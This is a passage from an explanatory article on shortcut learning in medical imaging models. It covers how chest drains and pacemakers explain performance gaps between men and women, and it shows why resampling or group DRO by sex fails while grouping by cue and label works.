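For digits, the accuracies also indicate how the model went wrong. Accuracy for the two digit colours was 96.9% and 91.7% on the validation data, and 79.3% and 59.9% on the test set. Alloula and colleagues do not report which colour did better on which set, but only one pairing is plausible, because the others would require accuracies above 108% on aligned digits. In that pairing, the colour with the higher validation accuracy had the lower test accuracy. The model got almost every aligned digit right in both colours, but it got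 only about 19% of conflicting digits right in that colour, compared with about 59% in the colour where the background was less reliable during training.

### When sex itself is the shortcut

In the examples so far, the audited attribute does not predict the label by itself. Research on medical shortcuts has paid more attention to cases where it does. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, created such a case with 10,000 chest X-rays. Of the women's images, 4,975 showed fluid around the lungs and 25 did not, and for men the numbers were reversed. A model trained on these images can do well by recognising sex and predicting "ill" for women. They also trained a model on 2,500 images of each combination of sex and diagnosis. On a balanced test set, the first model's accuracy on its worst combination was much lower than the second model's.

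An unrelated cue can produce a different pattern of errors from a shortcut based on sex. Suppose a model that uses sex as its cue is again right on 97% of aligned images and 55% of conflicting ones, and the test set has equal numbers of ill and healthy patients of each sex. It wrongly flags 45% of healthy women but only 3% of healthy men, and misses 45% of ill men but only 3% of ill women. Its accuracy is 76% for both sexes, so the accuracy gap is zero. With the pacemaker cue in the hospital's archive, women have more errors of both kinds. The model is wrong on 11.4% of both healthy and ill women, against 5.1% for men. This pattern is only a hint about which kind of cue the model uses, because an unrelated cue can also be unevenly spread between the sexes among healthy patients alone, in which case only the false positive rates differ.

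When the protected attribute is the shortcut, balancing the data on it can work well. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing*, trained models to detect fluid around the lungs and removed some images to vary the link between age and diagnosis. In one version of the data, ill patients were on average 11 years older than healthy ones, and in another there was no age difference. Among models from which age could be predicted about equally well, performance differed by an average of 47% per decade of age in those trained on the first version and by 1.6% in those trained on the second.

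Because these models contained similar amounts of information about age, that information alone could not explain why some were so much less fair. Achara and colleagues found the same with sex. A simple classifier predicted it from the internal features of their skewed model with an AUROC of 0.924, and from those of their balanced model with 0.909. But the amount of information can matter among models trained on the same data. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, found that chest X-ray models with more information about age, race or sex tended to have larger gaps in error rates. For detecting an enlarged heart, standard training left a 20-point gap in false negative rates between patients aged 18–40 and 80–100. Group DRO and a method that removes group information closed this gap with similar AUROC, at least on data from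 the same source as the training data.

A gap between protected groups does not show whether a shortcut caused it, or which kind. Jones, Castro and colleagues (2023), in *No Fair Lunch*, argue that different sources of bias in a dataset can look the same but need very different corrections. Brown and colleagues found a case where the protected attribute, age, seemed to be the obvious cause. Their skin model was much worse at recognising acne in older patients. Acne patients in the training data were on average 18.6 years younger than the others, and the model contained a lot of information about age. To test whether age was the shortcut, they trained versions with more and less of that information. Fairness did not change systematically, so they concluded that the cause was probably something else.

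## What explained the gap between men and women in chest X-ray models?

A pneumothorax is a lung collapse caused by air escaping into the chest cavity around the lung. Models that detect it in X-rays have often done better for one sex than for the other, and for several years researchers could not say why. Larrazabal and colleagues had shown that models do worse for whichever sex is scarce in the training data, but some of the gaps they found remained when the data contained equal numbers of men and women.

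One proposed explanation was that breast tissue can leave the lungs underexposed in an X-ray. Radiologists know that breast shadows make images harder to read. If this caused the gap, changing the training groups might do little to reduce it. Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues tested both explanations on two public datasets, NIH ChestX-ray14 and CheXpert, in *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias* (2023).

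### Testing sex balance and anatomy

Some patients in the NIH data had up to 184 images, so a few people could dominate training. The disease labels were also unreliable, because software had extracted them from radiologists' reports and could misread a note such as "no change from previous" as meaning the patient was healthy. Weng and colleagues therefore kept one image per patient, choosing an image labelled with the disease if the patient had any. This gave a considerably higher AUROC than picking each patient's image at random, which they took as evidence that many of the healthy labels were wrong.

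For each disease, they trained models on datasets of a fixed size in which 0%, 50% or 100% of the patients were women. They repeated this with ten random splits of the data and always tested on equal numbers of men and women. If the mix of patients were the only cause of the gap, models would do better on whichever sex they were trained on. For most combinations of disease and dataset, that did not happen. Pneumothorax models did better on men in the NIH data, even when every training patient was a woman, and better on women in CheXpert.

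Training on equal numbers of men and women, a simple correction based on the protected attribute, did not remove the gap. The reversal between datasets is also evidence against an anatomical explanation, since a biological difference between the sexes should have much the same effect in both. To test anatomy directly, Weng and colleagues removed the lower two fifths of every image, leaving only the part above the breasts. Performance fell slightly for both sexes, but the gap remained.

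Finally, they took models trained on one dataset and tested them on images from the other. The gap for pneumothorax was large only when the test images came from NIH, whichever dataset the model was trained on, so the cause seemed to lie largely in the test images. The gap formula predicts this result if both models rely on the same cue and that cue is more unevenly spread in one test set than in the other. Weng and colleagues did not identify a cue, but suggested label errors, image quality and other differences between the patients as possible causes.

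### Searching for badly served patients

Olesen and colleagues, a team that included Weng, continued the search with a slice discovery method. This is a procedure for finding slices, sets of similar images on which a model does unusually badly, without anyone having to label in advance what the images have in common. Their version has four steps:

1. Represent each image by the numbers that the trained classifier calculates just before its final prediction. The search then uses only information that the classifier itself could use.
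2. Compress these numbers to 128. The researchers add one layer to the network and train only that layer on the diagnosis, so that it tends to keep the information that matters for the prediction.
3. Group similar images with a Gaussian mixture model, which treats the data as a blend of overlapping bell-shaped clusters. A statistical criterion that penalises extra clusters sets their number. Ill and healthy patients go through this step separately, so that each cluster contains only one type of error.
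4. Rank the clusters by Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the truth, where 1 means ill and 0 means healthy. An ill patient given a probability of 0.9 adds 0.01 to the total, and one given 0.3 adds 0.49. The researchers also estimate the uncertainty of each score by resampling, so that a few odd images do not decide which cluster counts as worst.

AUROC would not work in the last step, because it compares ill patients with healthy ones and each cluster contains only one kind.

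The method finds clusters, but people still have to work out what distinguishes them. Olesen and colleagues checked whether the best and worst clusters differed in other diseases and in the known shortcut, chest drains (tubes that let out the trapped air). They had drain labels for 3,543 NIH images, all of ill patients, and for 972 CheXpert images of both ill and healthy patients. They kept all these images out of training.

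The models had worse Brier scores on ill patients without drains and on healthy patients with drains, which is consistent with using drains as a shortcut. One sentence in the paper describes the worst clusters the other way round, but this conflicts with the paper's scores and is probably a mistake. The models also gave a higher probability of pneumothorax when a drain was present, for both men and women and for both ill and healthy patients.

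*Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025) reports a later search of this kind, which also found failures that did not show up in comparisons by demographic group. Accuracy was below 60% in some chest X-ray subgroups, but around 90% in most. No group defined by the recorded attributes had accuracy that low, and the subgroups found in CheXpertPlus, an expanded version of CheXpert, did not correspond to sex, age or ethnicity.

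### Drains in men and women

Drains could explain a gap between the sexes only if they were distributed differently among men and women. Olesen and colleagues found that they were, but in a different way in each dataset:

| Patients with a chest drain | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| NIH, with pneumothorax | 49.5% | 42.8% |
| CheXpert, with pneumothorax | 50.5% | 50.2% |
| CheXpert, without pneumothorax | 23.0% | 14.7% |

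In the NIH data, ill men had drains more often than ill women, so the shortcut helped the model detect the disease more often in men. In CheXpert, ill men and women had drains about equally often, but healthy men had them more often than healthy women, so the shortcut caused more errors for men. This matches Weng and colleagues' earlier finding that models performed better for men in NIH but for women in CheXpert.

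A simple calculation shows how large such an effect could be. Let *p* be the share of ill patients with a drain and *q* the share of healthy patients with one. Suppose the model ranks a random ill patient above a random healthy one with probability *m* when both patients have a drain or neither does, *m* + *d* when only the ill patient has one, and *m* − *d* when only the healthy patient does. The ill patient alone has a drain in a share *p*(1 − *q*) of pairs, and the healthy patient alone in a share *q*(1 − *p*). The difference between these shares is *p* − *q*, so

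$$\text{AUROC}=m+d\,(p-q)$$

In the CheXpert sample, *p* − *q* is 0.275 for men and 0.355 for women. If *m* is 0.75 and *d* is 0.2, the AUROC is 0.805 for men and 0.821 for women, a gap of 1.6 points. Even with the largest possible *d*, 0.5, the gap would be only 4 points. If the true gap were much wider, drains could not fully explain it under these simple assumptions. The calculation is incomplete for NIH because nobody had labelled drains in the healthy patients.

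Olesen and colleagues then tested the explanation on CheXpert. They compared the AUROC for men and women on test images with the natural distribution of drains and on ones in which drains were equally common in both sexes. The gap was significant on the first set (*p* < 0.001) but not on the second (*p* > 0.1). They concluded that the drain shortcut caused a large part of the gap.

They also applied their method to atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, and noticed cables from heart monitors (ECGs) in many of the images. To check, they labelled 100 images from each of the best and worst clusters:

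| Images with ECG cables | Best cluster | Worst cluster |
|---|---|---|
| With atelectasis | 99% | 50% |
| Without atelectasis | 10% | 95% |

The models apparently used cables as a shortcut for detecting atelectasis. This could also explain a gap between men and women, but the paper doesn't report how common cables were in each sex or include a test with cables balanced between the sexes. The evidence therefore doesn't yet show that the shortcut caused the gap for atelectasis.

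### How strong is the evidence for drains?

The balanced test covered only CheXpert, where Weng and colleagues had found that models did better on women. The same test was impossible in NIH, where models did worse on women, because labels for healthy patients were missing. The difference in drains among ill NIH patients is in the direction that would explain the gap, but no one showed that the NIH gap disappears when drains are equally common in men and women.

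A non-significant difference also does not prove equality. A gap can stop being significant because it has shrunk or because the measurement has become noisier, and balancing a test set usually means discarding images, which adds noise. Olesen and colleagues compared AUROCs from ten random splits of the same data. These splits share patients, so the *p*-values are better evidence of how consistent the gap was across runs than of whether it would appear in new patients. An estimate of how much the gap shrank, with a margin of error, would have been more informative.

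An older experiment gives some reason to think that drains do not explain the whole gap. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues chose images so that either all or none of the ill patients in each test set had drains, and no healthy patients did. Drains were therefore equally common in men and women with the same diagnosis, but AUROC was still generally higher for women. Each test set had only 600 images, and the researchers did not report whether the difference was significant. They suggested that sex and the shortcut might interact in ways that needed more study.

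Patients with drains may differ from other patients in ways that affect a model's performance. If doctors put drains mainly in patients with a large pneumothorax, for instance, a model might do well on those patients because a large pneumothorax is easier to see. Making drains equally common in the men and women in the test set may therefore also have made the two groups more alike in other respects, such as how ill they were. The best and worst clusters also differed in other diseases, which Olesen and colleagues acknowledge could contribute to the gap.

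Two findings make this less likely to be the full explanation. First, healthy patients with drains also received higher scores, though they had no pneumothorax to see unless their labels were wrong. Second, *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models* (2025) looked only at small pneumothoraces and found that most models classified them well when a chest tube was visible. Without a tube, no model did better than chance when researchers trained only a simple classifier on top of the frozen model.

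The drain labels have weaknesses too. For CheXpert, two data science students with no experience of medical imaging labelled images until they had found 300 ill patients with drains, discarding images they could not agree on. The percentages in the table are therefore not from a random sample of CheXpert patients. For the NIH data, two of the researchers, neither with a medical background, examined 3,709 images, and the team kept the 3,543 on which both were certain (Cheplygina, Damgaard and colleagues, 2023, *Augmenting Chest X-ray Datasets with Non-Expert Annotations*). These labels seem fairly good, since a drain detector trained on them reached AUROCs of about 0.93 and 0.90 on two sets labelled by a radiologist. But if non-experts found drains harder to see in women, labelling errors would explain part of the seven-point difference in the NIH data.

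Not every model that uses drains shows a clear gap between the sexes. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues, 2025) tested six models that had learned to match X-rays with text. Five did better at detecting pneumothorax in images with drains, but differences between men and women across six diseases seemed smaller than those between age groups. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) found significant sex differences in AUROC in only one of five chest X-ray datasets. These results are consistent with the drain explanation, since the gap formula predicts no gap where drains are evenly spread.

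### Removing the shortcut in training

Olesen and colleagues changed the test images but not the models. In terms of the gap formula, they made the cue equally common in both sexes, whereas a mitigation method would have to make the model rely on it less. A hospital cannot choose how many of its male and female patients have drains, so it would need to reduce the model's reliance on them. The researchers recommended methods that target the shortcut over methods that only equalise performance between groups, which often do so by making the model worse for the group it served better. They did not test this advice, and they warned that removing several shortcuts at once remains difficult. A model that can no longer use drains might rely on another cue that is more common in one sex.

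Petersen, who worked on both of the earlier studies, has since tested methods that group patients by whether they had a drain. In *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, Kina and Petersen (2026) built training data from CheXpert in which 75% of ill patients and 25% of healthy ones had a drain. After standard training, a model had an AUROC of 0.995 on test images of ill patients with drains and healthy patients without them, but only 0.23 on images of ill patients without drains and healthy patients with them. An AUROC of 0.23 means that the model usually scored the healthy patients in that second group as more likely to be ill than the ill ones.

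Their most effective correction for this model left the network unchanged and adjusted its scores separately for patients with and without drains. In data like these, with equal numbers of ill and healthy patients, those with a drain have a 75% chance of being ill and those without have a 25% chance. The correction removes this difference in baseline risk from the scores, so that 0.75 with a drain and 0.25 without one both become 0.5. Afterwards, the AUROC was 0.73 on both kinds of image, so the network had evidently learned real signs of the disease as well as the shortcut. But the test sets had only 100 images each, and a hospital using this correction would need to know whether each new patient had a drain.

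Changing how a model is trained can also reduce its reliance on drains. In *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (Zhao, Cornejo Merodio and colleagues, 2026), an AI coding agent developed a pneumothorax model after a clinician warned it about drains. The agent trained a detector to supply the missing drain labels, balanced the training data across combinations of pneumothorax and drain, and used adversarial training to remove information about drains from the model's representation. The correlation between predictions and drains, controlling for pneumothorax, fell from 0.53 to 0.07. AUROC on images without drains rose in all five test datasets, including from 0.701 to 0.898 in the one from Nagoya, Japan. Because the agent made several changes together, the result does not show how much the balancing contributed.

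Both teams compared images by whether drains were present or misleading, and neither compared men with women. To learn whether such a correction closes the gap, researchers would need to measure the AUROC for each sex before and after the correction, on test patients with the natural distribution of drains.

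## What happens when only the training groups are changed?

Alloula and colleagues tested whether training a model to rely less on a cue can close a performance gap between audited groups. They built data to resemble the chest drain case and trained models with each mitigation method repeatedly, changing only the training groups between runs. They always compared performance between the same audited groups. Within one method, any difference in results therefore came from the choice of training groups or from chance.

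### The data

The researchers adapted four public datasets. Two are CheXpert and CelebA, mentioned earlier. The others are MNIST, which contains handwritten digits, and Civil Comments, which contains online comments, some of them toxic.

| Dataset | Label | Cue | Audited attribute | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Even or odd digit | Black or white background | Red or green digit | 60,000 |
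| CheXpert | Fluid around the lungs | Pacemaker | Sex | 3,225 |
| CelebA | Blond hair | Perceived gender | Smiling | 12,500 |
| Civil Comments | Toxicity | Mention of gender | Mention of religion | 8,900 |

In the training data, the two labels were equally common, as were the two cue values and the two audited groups. The cue matched the label for 95% of one audited group and 80% of the other, as in the hospital archive described earlier. In the test data, all eight combinations of label, cue and audited attribute were equally common, so the cue matched the label half the time and carried no information about it.

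For the digits, Alloula and colleagues could produce these proportions by colouring the images. For the other datasets they had to select real examples that matched the proportions, which kept the numbers small. Only 4,862 CheXpert images had pacemaker labels, and balancing them by disease and sex left 3,225. Even if all of these were used for training, only about 40 would show ill patients without a pacemaker in the sex where the cue was more reliable, and about 40 would show healthy patients of that sex with one. A model would have little besides these 80 or so images to learn from that pacemakers can be a misleading cue in that group.

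### Methods and groupings

The study covers the four mitigation methods described in the first section. Resampling and group DRO change how much each training group counts, while DomainInd and CFair change the model itself.

For resampling and group DRO, the researchers tried 15 groupings. Three used a single variable: the label, the cue or the audited attribute. Others combined the cue with the label, the audited attribute with the label, or all three. One separated aligned examples from conflicting ones, and one assigned examples to four groups at random. Two more split each group of an existing grouping in half at random. The last five used the cue and the label, but with between 1% and 50% of the group labels wrong. DomainInd and CFair need both labels in every group, so for them the researchers dropped the groupings that separate the labels and added a few others, for a total of 12.

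They repeated each run with three random seeds and averaged the results. Running every combination of method, grouping, dataset and seed would produce 648 models, plus 12 from standard training, but the paper reports 306 in total. It refers in places to "both datasets", so the lower number may date from a draft with fewer datasets. The mismatch leaves some doubt about whether the researchers ran every combination.

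To keep the comparison simple, they chose settings such as the learning rate using standard training, then used the same settings for every method. This probably understates what the methods can do. Sagawa and colleagues, for example, found that group DRO helped little on CelebA until they greatly increased the penalty on large parameter values. The shared settings affect the comparison between groupings less, since they were the same for every grouping.

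Alloula and colleagues measured accuracy for the groups defined by the audited attribute and, separately, for those defined by the cue. They kept these groups fixed throughout and do not advocate changing them.

### Results of standard training

Models trained the standard way did well on validation data, where the cue was as predictive as in training, but much worse on the unbiased test set.

| Dataset | Accuracy, validation data | Accuracy, unbiased test set | Gap by audited attribute, test set | Gap by cue, test set |
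|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 94.3% | 69.8% | 19.4 points | 0.8 points |
| CheXpert | 89.8% | 65.9% | 5.2 points | 22.0 points |
| CelebA | 95.4% | 86.5% | 0.9 points | 5.5 points |
| Civil Comments | 88.6% | 72.6% | 0.6 points | 0.4 points |

The models had clearly relied on the cue. When pacemakers stopped predicting the diagnosis, accuracy on X-rays fell by 24 points, to not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

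Developers usually have only data like the validation data, in which the audited attribute would have looked like the one to correct. In the X-ray task, the gap was 11.6 points between the sexes and 5.8 points between patients with and without pacemakers. In the other three datasets, the gap by audited attribute was several times the gap by cue. Alloula and colleagues conclude that a standard approach would have been to group by the audited attribute, alone or with the label.

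They also describe the gap by audited attribute as particularly pronounced on the unbiased test set, but this is true only for the digits. On the X-ray test set, the gap by pacemaker was about four times the gap by sex. If the hospital's developers had such test data with pacemaker labels, an ordinary audit would have pointed them towards the pacemaker.

### The effect on the audited groups

The main result compares groupings by worst-group accuracy and accuracy gap, both measured across the audited groups on the unbiased test set. The figures are averaged over the four datasets and over resampling and group DRO.

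| Training groups | Number of groups | Worst-group accuracy | Accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard training) | | 70.5% | 6.4 points |
| Audited attribute | 2 | 69.4% | 7.2 points |
| Audited attribute and label | 4 | 69.9% | 7.4 points |
| Cue | 2 | 69.6% | 7.4 points |
| Label | 2 | 69.6% | 7.7 points |
| Random | 4 | 69.3% | 7.5 points |
| Aligned or conflicting | 2 | 77.2% | 4.0 points |
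| Cue and label | 4 | 77.9% | 3.2 points |
| Cue, label and audited attribute | 8 | 79.2% | 2.0 points |

Grouping by the cue and the label halved the gap between men and women and raised worst-group accuracy by more than seven points. Grouping by sex, the audited attribute, did neither, and its results were almost the same as those for random groups.

In the table, the five groupings that failed had a worst-group accuracy between 69.3% and 69.9%, while the three that worked reached at least 77.2%. Grouping by cue and label with half of the group labels wrong fell in between, at 74.1%. The groupings that worked separate aligned from conflicting examples. Grouping by the cue alone does not, because the group of patients with pacemakers contains both ill patients, for whom the cue is right, and healthy ones, for whom it is wrong. Developers who knew the pacemaker was the problem and resampled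 by pacemaker alone would therefore not have improved worst-group accuracy.

The best grouping combined sex, the audited attribute, with the cue and the label. So these results are evidence against using sex without the cue, but not against including it in the training groups. Adding sex to the cue and label improved worst-group accuracy by only 1.3 points, however, and the standard deviations for the two groupings were 1.3 and 2.0 points.

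The experiment contradicts both beliefs about grouping set out earlier, at least for resampling and group DRO on these data. Grouping by the audited attribute did not reduce the gap compared with standard training, and other groupings reduced it a good deal.

### Why balancing the audited groups could not help

For resampling, part of this result followed from the design. The two audited groups were already the same size, so drawing them equally often changed nothing. In the hospital's archive of 4,000 images, half the patients are men. Resampling by sex means drawing at random from the men's images half the time and from the women's images the other half, which gives every image the same chance as before. Resampling by both sex and diagnosis also makes no difference, because ill men, healthy men, ill women and healthy women each already make up a quarter of the archive.

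Group DRO had more freedom because it could give one sex more weight than the other, but it could not have gained much from this. Conflicting examples make up 12.5% of the training data. If group DRO put all its weight on the sex in which the cue was less reliable, that share would rise only to 20%. Balancing the groups by cue and label raises it to 50%.

Real datasets are often unbalanced, and then grouping by sex can help somewhat even when a pacemaker causes the gap. Suppose the archive had 3,600 men and 400 women, and the pacemaker cue was right for 95% of the men and 80% of the women. The cue would be wrong in 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 20% = 6.5% of the training images. Resampling so that men and women appear equally often would raise that share to 12.5%, because the cue is wrong more often for women. Grouping by pacemaker and diagnosis could raise it much further.

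Alloula and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only one kind of bias. Their data contain a spurious correlation, but no group is under-represented, has less accurate labels, or differs in how the disease looks. Larrazabal and colleagues showed that under-representation by itself can create a gap between the sexes. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a gap between men and women can exist for reasons that balancing the sexes does not address, but it does not show how often this happens in practice.

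### How much the result depends on the digits

The average gap of 6.4 points after standard training comes mostly from the digits, which account for about three quarters of the total.

This limits what we can learn from the other datasets about closing the gap. A gap cannot fall below zero, so removing it completely in X-rays, faces and comments would have lowered the average over the four datasets by only 1.7 points. Grouping by cue and label lowered the average by 3.2 points, and grouping by cue, label and the audited attribute lowered it by 4.4, so at least 1.5 and 2.7 points of these reductions, respectively, must have come from the digits. MNIST is also the least realistic of the four datasets, with colours that the researchers added. It is the only one for which they trained a small network from scratch rather than using a pretrained one.

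Worst-group accuracy is better evidence, because the digit dataset alone cannot explain the improvement. Across the four datasets, the worst-off audited group did 8.5 points better on average with cue-and-label groups than with groups based on the audited attribute. In the most favourable case, the gain was 21 points. If that was the largest gain on any dataset, the other three must have averaged more than four points.

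The variation between runs supports the same conclusion. Worst-group accuracy was 7.4 points higher with grouping by cue and label than with standard training, a difference of about three times the standard deviation of either result. The gap was 3.2 points smaller, but its standard deviation was 4.5 points with standard training and 3.0 with the grouping. Some of the deviations for the gap are also hard to interpret. For comments, the gap after standard training was 0.6 points with a deviation of 4.7, which is impossible if all three gaps were positive. Either gaps in opposite directions cancelled out in the average, or the deviation measures something other than the variation in the gap. Each model was run only three times, and the whole study took about 40 hours of computing on Nvidia A100 chips, so more runs would have settled this with little extra computing.

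The choice of test data also matters. The X-ray comparison of groupings uses the gap between the sexes on the unbiased test set as its baseline, and that gap was less than half the gap on the validation data. A hospital whose patients resemble the training data would want to know how the larger gap changes. In the earlier worked example, such a gap also shrank, but mostly because the model became less accurate for men.

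The unbiased test set also favours some groupings. Balancing the training data by cue, label and audited attribute gives it exactly the same mix of examples as the test set, so that grouping had an advantage. The test set is reasonable if the developers expect the cue, a pacemaker, to be useless for predicting the disease where the hospital will use the model, but they need a different one if they expect it to remain predictive there.

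### Overall performance

All the audited groups shared in most of the improvement. Alloula and colleagues measured performance mainly by AUROC on the unbiased test set, and the groupings that narrowed the gap between the audited groups also tended to raise the overall AUROC. The gap did not narrow through worse performance on the better-served group. A model that has stopped using pacemakers as a shortcut makes fewer mistakes on both sexes when pacemakers don't predict the label.

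Some groupings raised AUROC by more than 0.07 compared with standard training, and others lowered it by up to 0.08. Standard training reached an AUROC of 0.740 on X-rays, 0.792 on digits, 0.805 on comments and 0.943 on faces, so faces left the least room for improvement. Even a perfect model would have gained less than 0.06 there.

DomainInd and CFair improved less than resampling and group DRO. Their best grouping was generally the cue alone, the closest they can come to grouping by cue and label. DomainInd gained 0.07 on X-rays when it had one head for patients with pacemakers and another for patients without. It also gained on faces and comments. On digits, the dataset that contributed most to the results for resampling and group DRO, it did no better than standard training, whichever grouping it used.

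### Did grouping by the audited attribute do harm?

Alloula and colleagues write that grouping by the audited attribute for training lowered AUROC in 10 of 16 experiments, presumably one for each pairing of a dataset with a method, and had no effect in "the remaining 4". Those figures cover only 14 experiments, so either one of the numbers is a mistake or AUROC improved in the other two.

The strength of the evidence for harm depends on the method. With resampling and group DRO, worst-group accuracy across the audited groups fell only slightly, from 70.5% to 69.4%, or about half a standard deviation. Random groups did just as badly. They all have roughly the same composition, so reweighting them cannot teach the model anything false about the cue. The researchers suggest that both methods are slightly worse than standard training when the mix of data is the same. Their settings, chosen to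 suit standard training, could also have contributed. On this evidence, a developer who resamples by sex when sex is already balanced wastes effort and perhaps loses a little accuracy.

Losses could be larger for methods that alter the model. With CFair, grouping the digits by colour reduced AUROC by up to 0.14, possibly because grouping by the audited attribute trains the encoder to hide that attribute but not the cue. DomainInd has a related problem if it uses separate heads for men and women. One head then trains only on the sex in which the pacemaker predicts the label correctly 95% of the time, so it is more likely to rely on the pacemaker than a shared head would be.

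Based on these results, the researchers cautiously suggest that developers who do not know what is causing a gap may do better not to attempt mitigation. The random groups support this, since they show that the methods can do harm even when the groups contain no information. But the advice rests on data in which the audited attribute could not have been the right one to use for the training groups. If women are scarce in the training data, a developer who followed the advice might skip a correction that works.

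### Do finer groups help?

Developers often have to decide how finely to divide people, for example into two age bands or ten. In these experiments, using finer groups made almost no difference to worst-group accuracy. Splitting each cue-and-label group in two changed it from 77.9% to 77.8%, and splitting each group based on audited attribute and label in two changed it from 69.9% to 70.0%.

One would expect this, because the splits were random. Two random halves of a group contain the same mix of aligned and conflicting examples as the whole, so drawing both halves equally often gives the same training data as before. A split by age is different, because the older half of a group may contain more pacemakers than the younger half.

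Only Civil Comments allowed a test with real subdivisions. Alloula and colleagues separated comments that mention men, those that mention another gender and those that mention none, rather than dividing them only by whether they mention gender. For religion, they separated Christianity from other religions. Neither change significantly affected AUROC for resampling or group DRO. They infer that finer groups are unlikely to do harm and may help developers who are unsure which attribute matters. This conclusion is tentative because the test used one dataset and went only from two categories to three. Much finer groups would eventually contain only a handful of examples each, which increases the risk of memorisation under resampling.

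### Variations and related findings

The researchers checked whether the pattern depended on how extreme the bias was by rebuilding the digit dataset so that the cue was right for 85% of one audited group and 70% of the other, instead of 95% and 80%. All the results improved, as expected when a shortcut is less reliable, but the same groupings still did best. They also reduced the digit dataset from 60,000 images to 7,000, to see whether the small size of the other datasets might have distorted the results, and found largely similar trends. Both checks used only digits, so they give less evidence about other kinds of task. The choice of groups also mattered for Just Train Twice, a method that needs groups only to select a model.

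A 2024 workshop paper, *On Optimal Subgroups for Group Distributionally Robust Optimisation*, had reported the main finding on a smaller scale. It tested only group DRO, on a toy image task, with groups that included coarse, noisy and random ones. Group DRO failed completely when the groups mixed examples where the spurious correlation held with ones where it did not. With suitable groups, it made the model much fairer and slightly more accurate overall. The 2025 study extended this to four methods and to real images and text.

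The idea that group DRO needs the right groups dates back at least to a 2021 paper by Zhou, Ma, Michel and Neubig, which Alloula and colleagues name as the closest earlier work. In that paper's example, too, group DRO failed because the groups did not separate out the examples that contradicted the shortcut. But the paper covered only one method and one kind of flawed grouping, which Alloula and colleagues call somewhat unrealistic.

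Badly chosen groups may also help explain the disappointing results of Zong and colleagues, who used the same protected attributes for training and auditing. *FairSelect* (2026), an evaluation of fairness methods, found that only a minority of runs with a single method improved fairness, while many did not help or made disparities worse. The same methods did reduce disparities in datasets designed to match their assumptions, just as cue-and-label groups worked on data built to contain the problem they address.

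But neither evaluation shows that the training groups caused the failures. The methods could also have failed because the datasets were too small, the labels were wrong, or the scarce groups lacked information that reweighting cannot supply. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would have to repeat such evaluations with the same data and methods but different training groups, which requires labels for the suspected cues.

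## Why do some groupings remove the gap and others not?

Resampling and group DRO change how much each training group counts, but not the mix of examples inside it. If the pacemaker cue is wrong for 5% of the men's X-rays, it is still wrong for 5% of them after the developers double the weight on men.

Let *P*(*j*) be the share of the training data that has a particular combination *j* of diagnosis, pacemaker and sex, and let *P*(*g*) be the share in training group *g*. If the group contains that combination and the method gives the group a weight *w*<sub>g</sub>, the combination's new share is

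$$P_w(j)=w_g\,\frac{P(j)}{P(g)}$$

Changing a group's weight does not change the ratio between two combinations of pacemaker status and illness within that group. To weaken the link between pacemakers and illness, developers therefore need groups that differ in how often the pacemaker cue is wrong.

### The eight combinations

The hospital's archive of 4,000 images has the same proportions as the training data of Alloula and colleagues. Diagnosis, pacemaker and sex form eight combinations, but ill and healthy patients mirror each other, so four shares describe all eight. For example, ill men with a pacemaker and healthy men without one each make up 950 of the 4,000 images, or 0.2375. The table gives the shares for one diagnosis after the developers have sampled each training group equally often. These shares add up to a half.

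| Training groups | Men, aligned | Men, conflicting | Women, aligned | Women, conflicting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard training) | 0.2375 | 0.0125 | 0.200 | 0.050 |
| Sex | 0.2375 | 0.0125 | 0.200 | 0.050 |
| Sex and diagnosis | 0.2375 | 0.0125 | 0.200 | 0.050 |
| Pacemaker and diagnosis | 0.136 | 0.050 | 0.114 | 0.200 |
| Pacemaker, diagnosis and sex | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 |

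Grouping by sex, or by sex and diagnosis, changes nothing, because those groups are already the same size. Reweighing, the method in AI Fairness 360, has no effect either. Sex and diagnosis are unrelated in the archive, so every weight is 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.25 = 1.

Unequal weights do little better. If the developers group by diagnosis alone or by pacemaker alone, the cue is wrong for 12.5% of each group, so no set of weights can change that figure. If they group by sex, the cue is wrong for 20% of women and 5% of men, and positive weights can only produce a figure between the two. To reach 50%, the developers would need a weight of 3 on women and −2 on men, since 3 × 20% − 2 × 5% = 50%, and a negative weight would reward the model for its mistakes on men. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) describes a 2021 variant of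 group DRO that allows such combinations, but it still assumes a fixed mix inside each group.

Developers who group by sex in effect leave the conflicting images out of their objective. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) proves that this can do harm. When group DRO omits a group, the model from standard training and a model that does worse on the omitted group can both be optimal for the remaining groups. The proof shows only that such cases exist, not that every omitted group suffers.

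Grouping by pacemaker and diagnosis works because it puts aligned and conflicting images in different groups. The archive has 1,750 ill patients with a pacemaker and 250 without. After resampling, each of these groups makes up a quarter of the training data. Four fifths of the ill patients without a pacemaker are women, so ill women without one rise from 5% to 20% of the training data, and ill men without one rise from 1.25% to 5%. Resampling has the same effect among healthy patients, so a pacemaker no longer predicts illness in the resampled data as a whole.

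### What remains after balancing cue and label

The pacemaker still predicts the diagnosis within each sex, though. After resampling by pacemaker and diagnosis, 73% of the men's images are aligned (0.136 out of 0.186) but only 36% of the women's (0.114 out of 0.314). A pacemaker is therefore still a sign of illness in men but is now a sign of health in women.

This happens because the method applies the same correction to men and women. Aligned images outnumber conflicting ones by 7:1 in the whole archive, so resampling divides the odds of an aligned image by 7 for both sexes. The odds fall from 19:1 to about 2.7:1 for men, which is too small a correction, and from 4:1 to 4:7 for women, which is too large.

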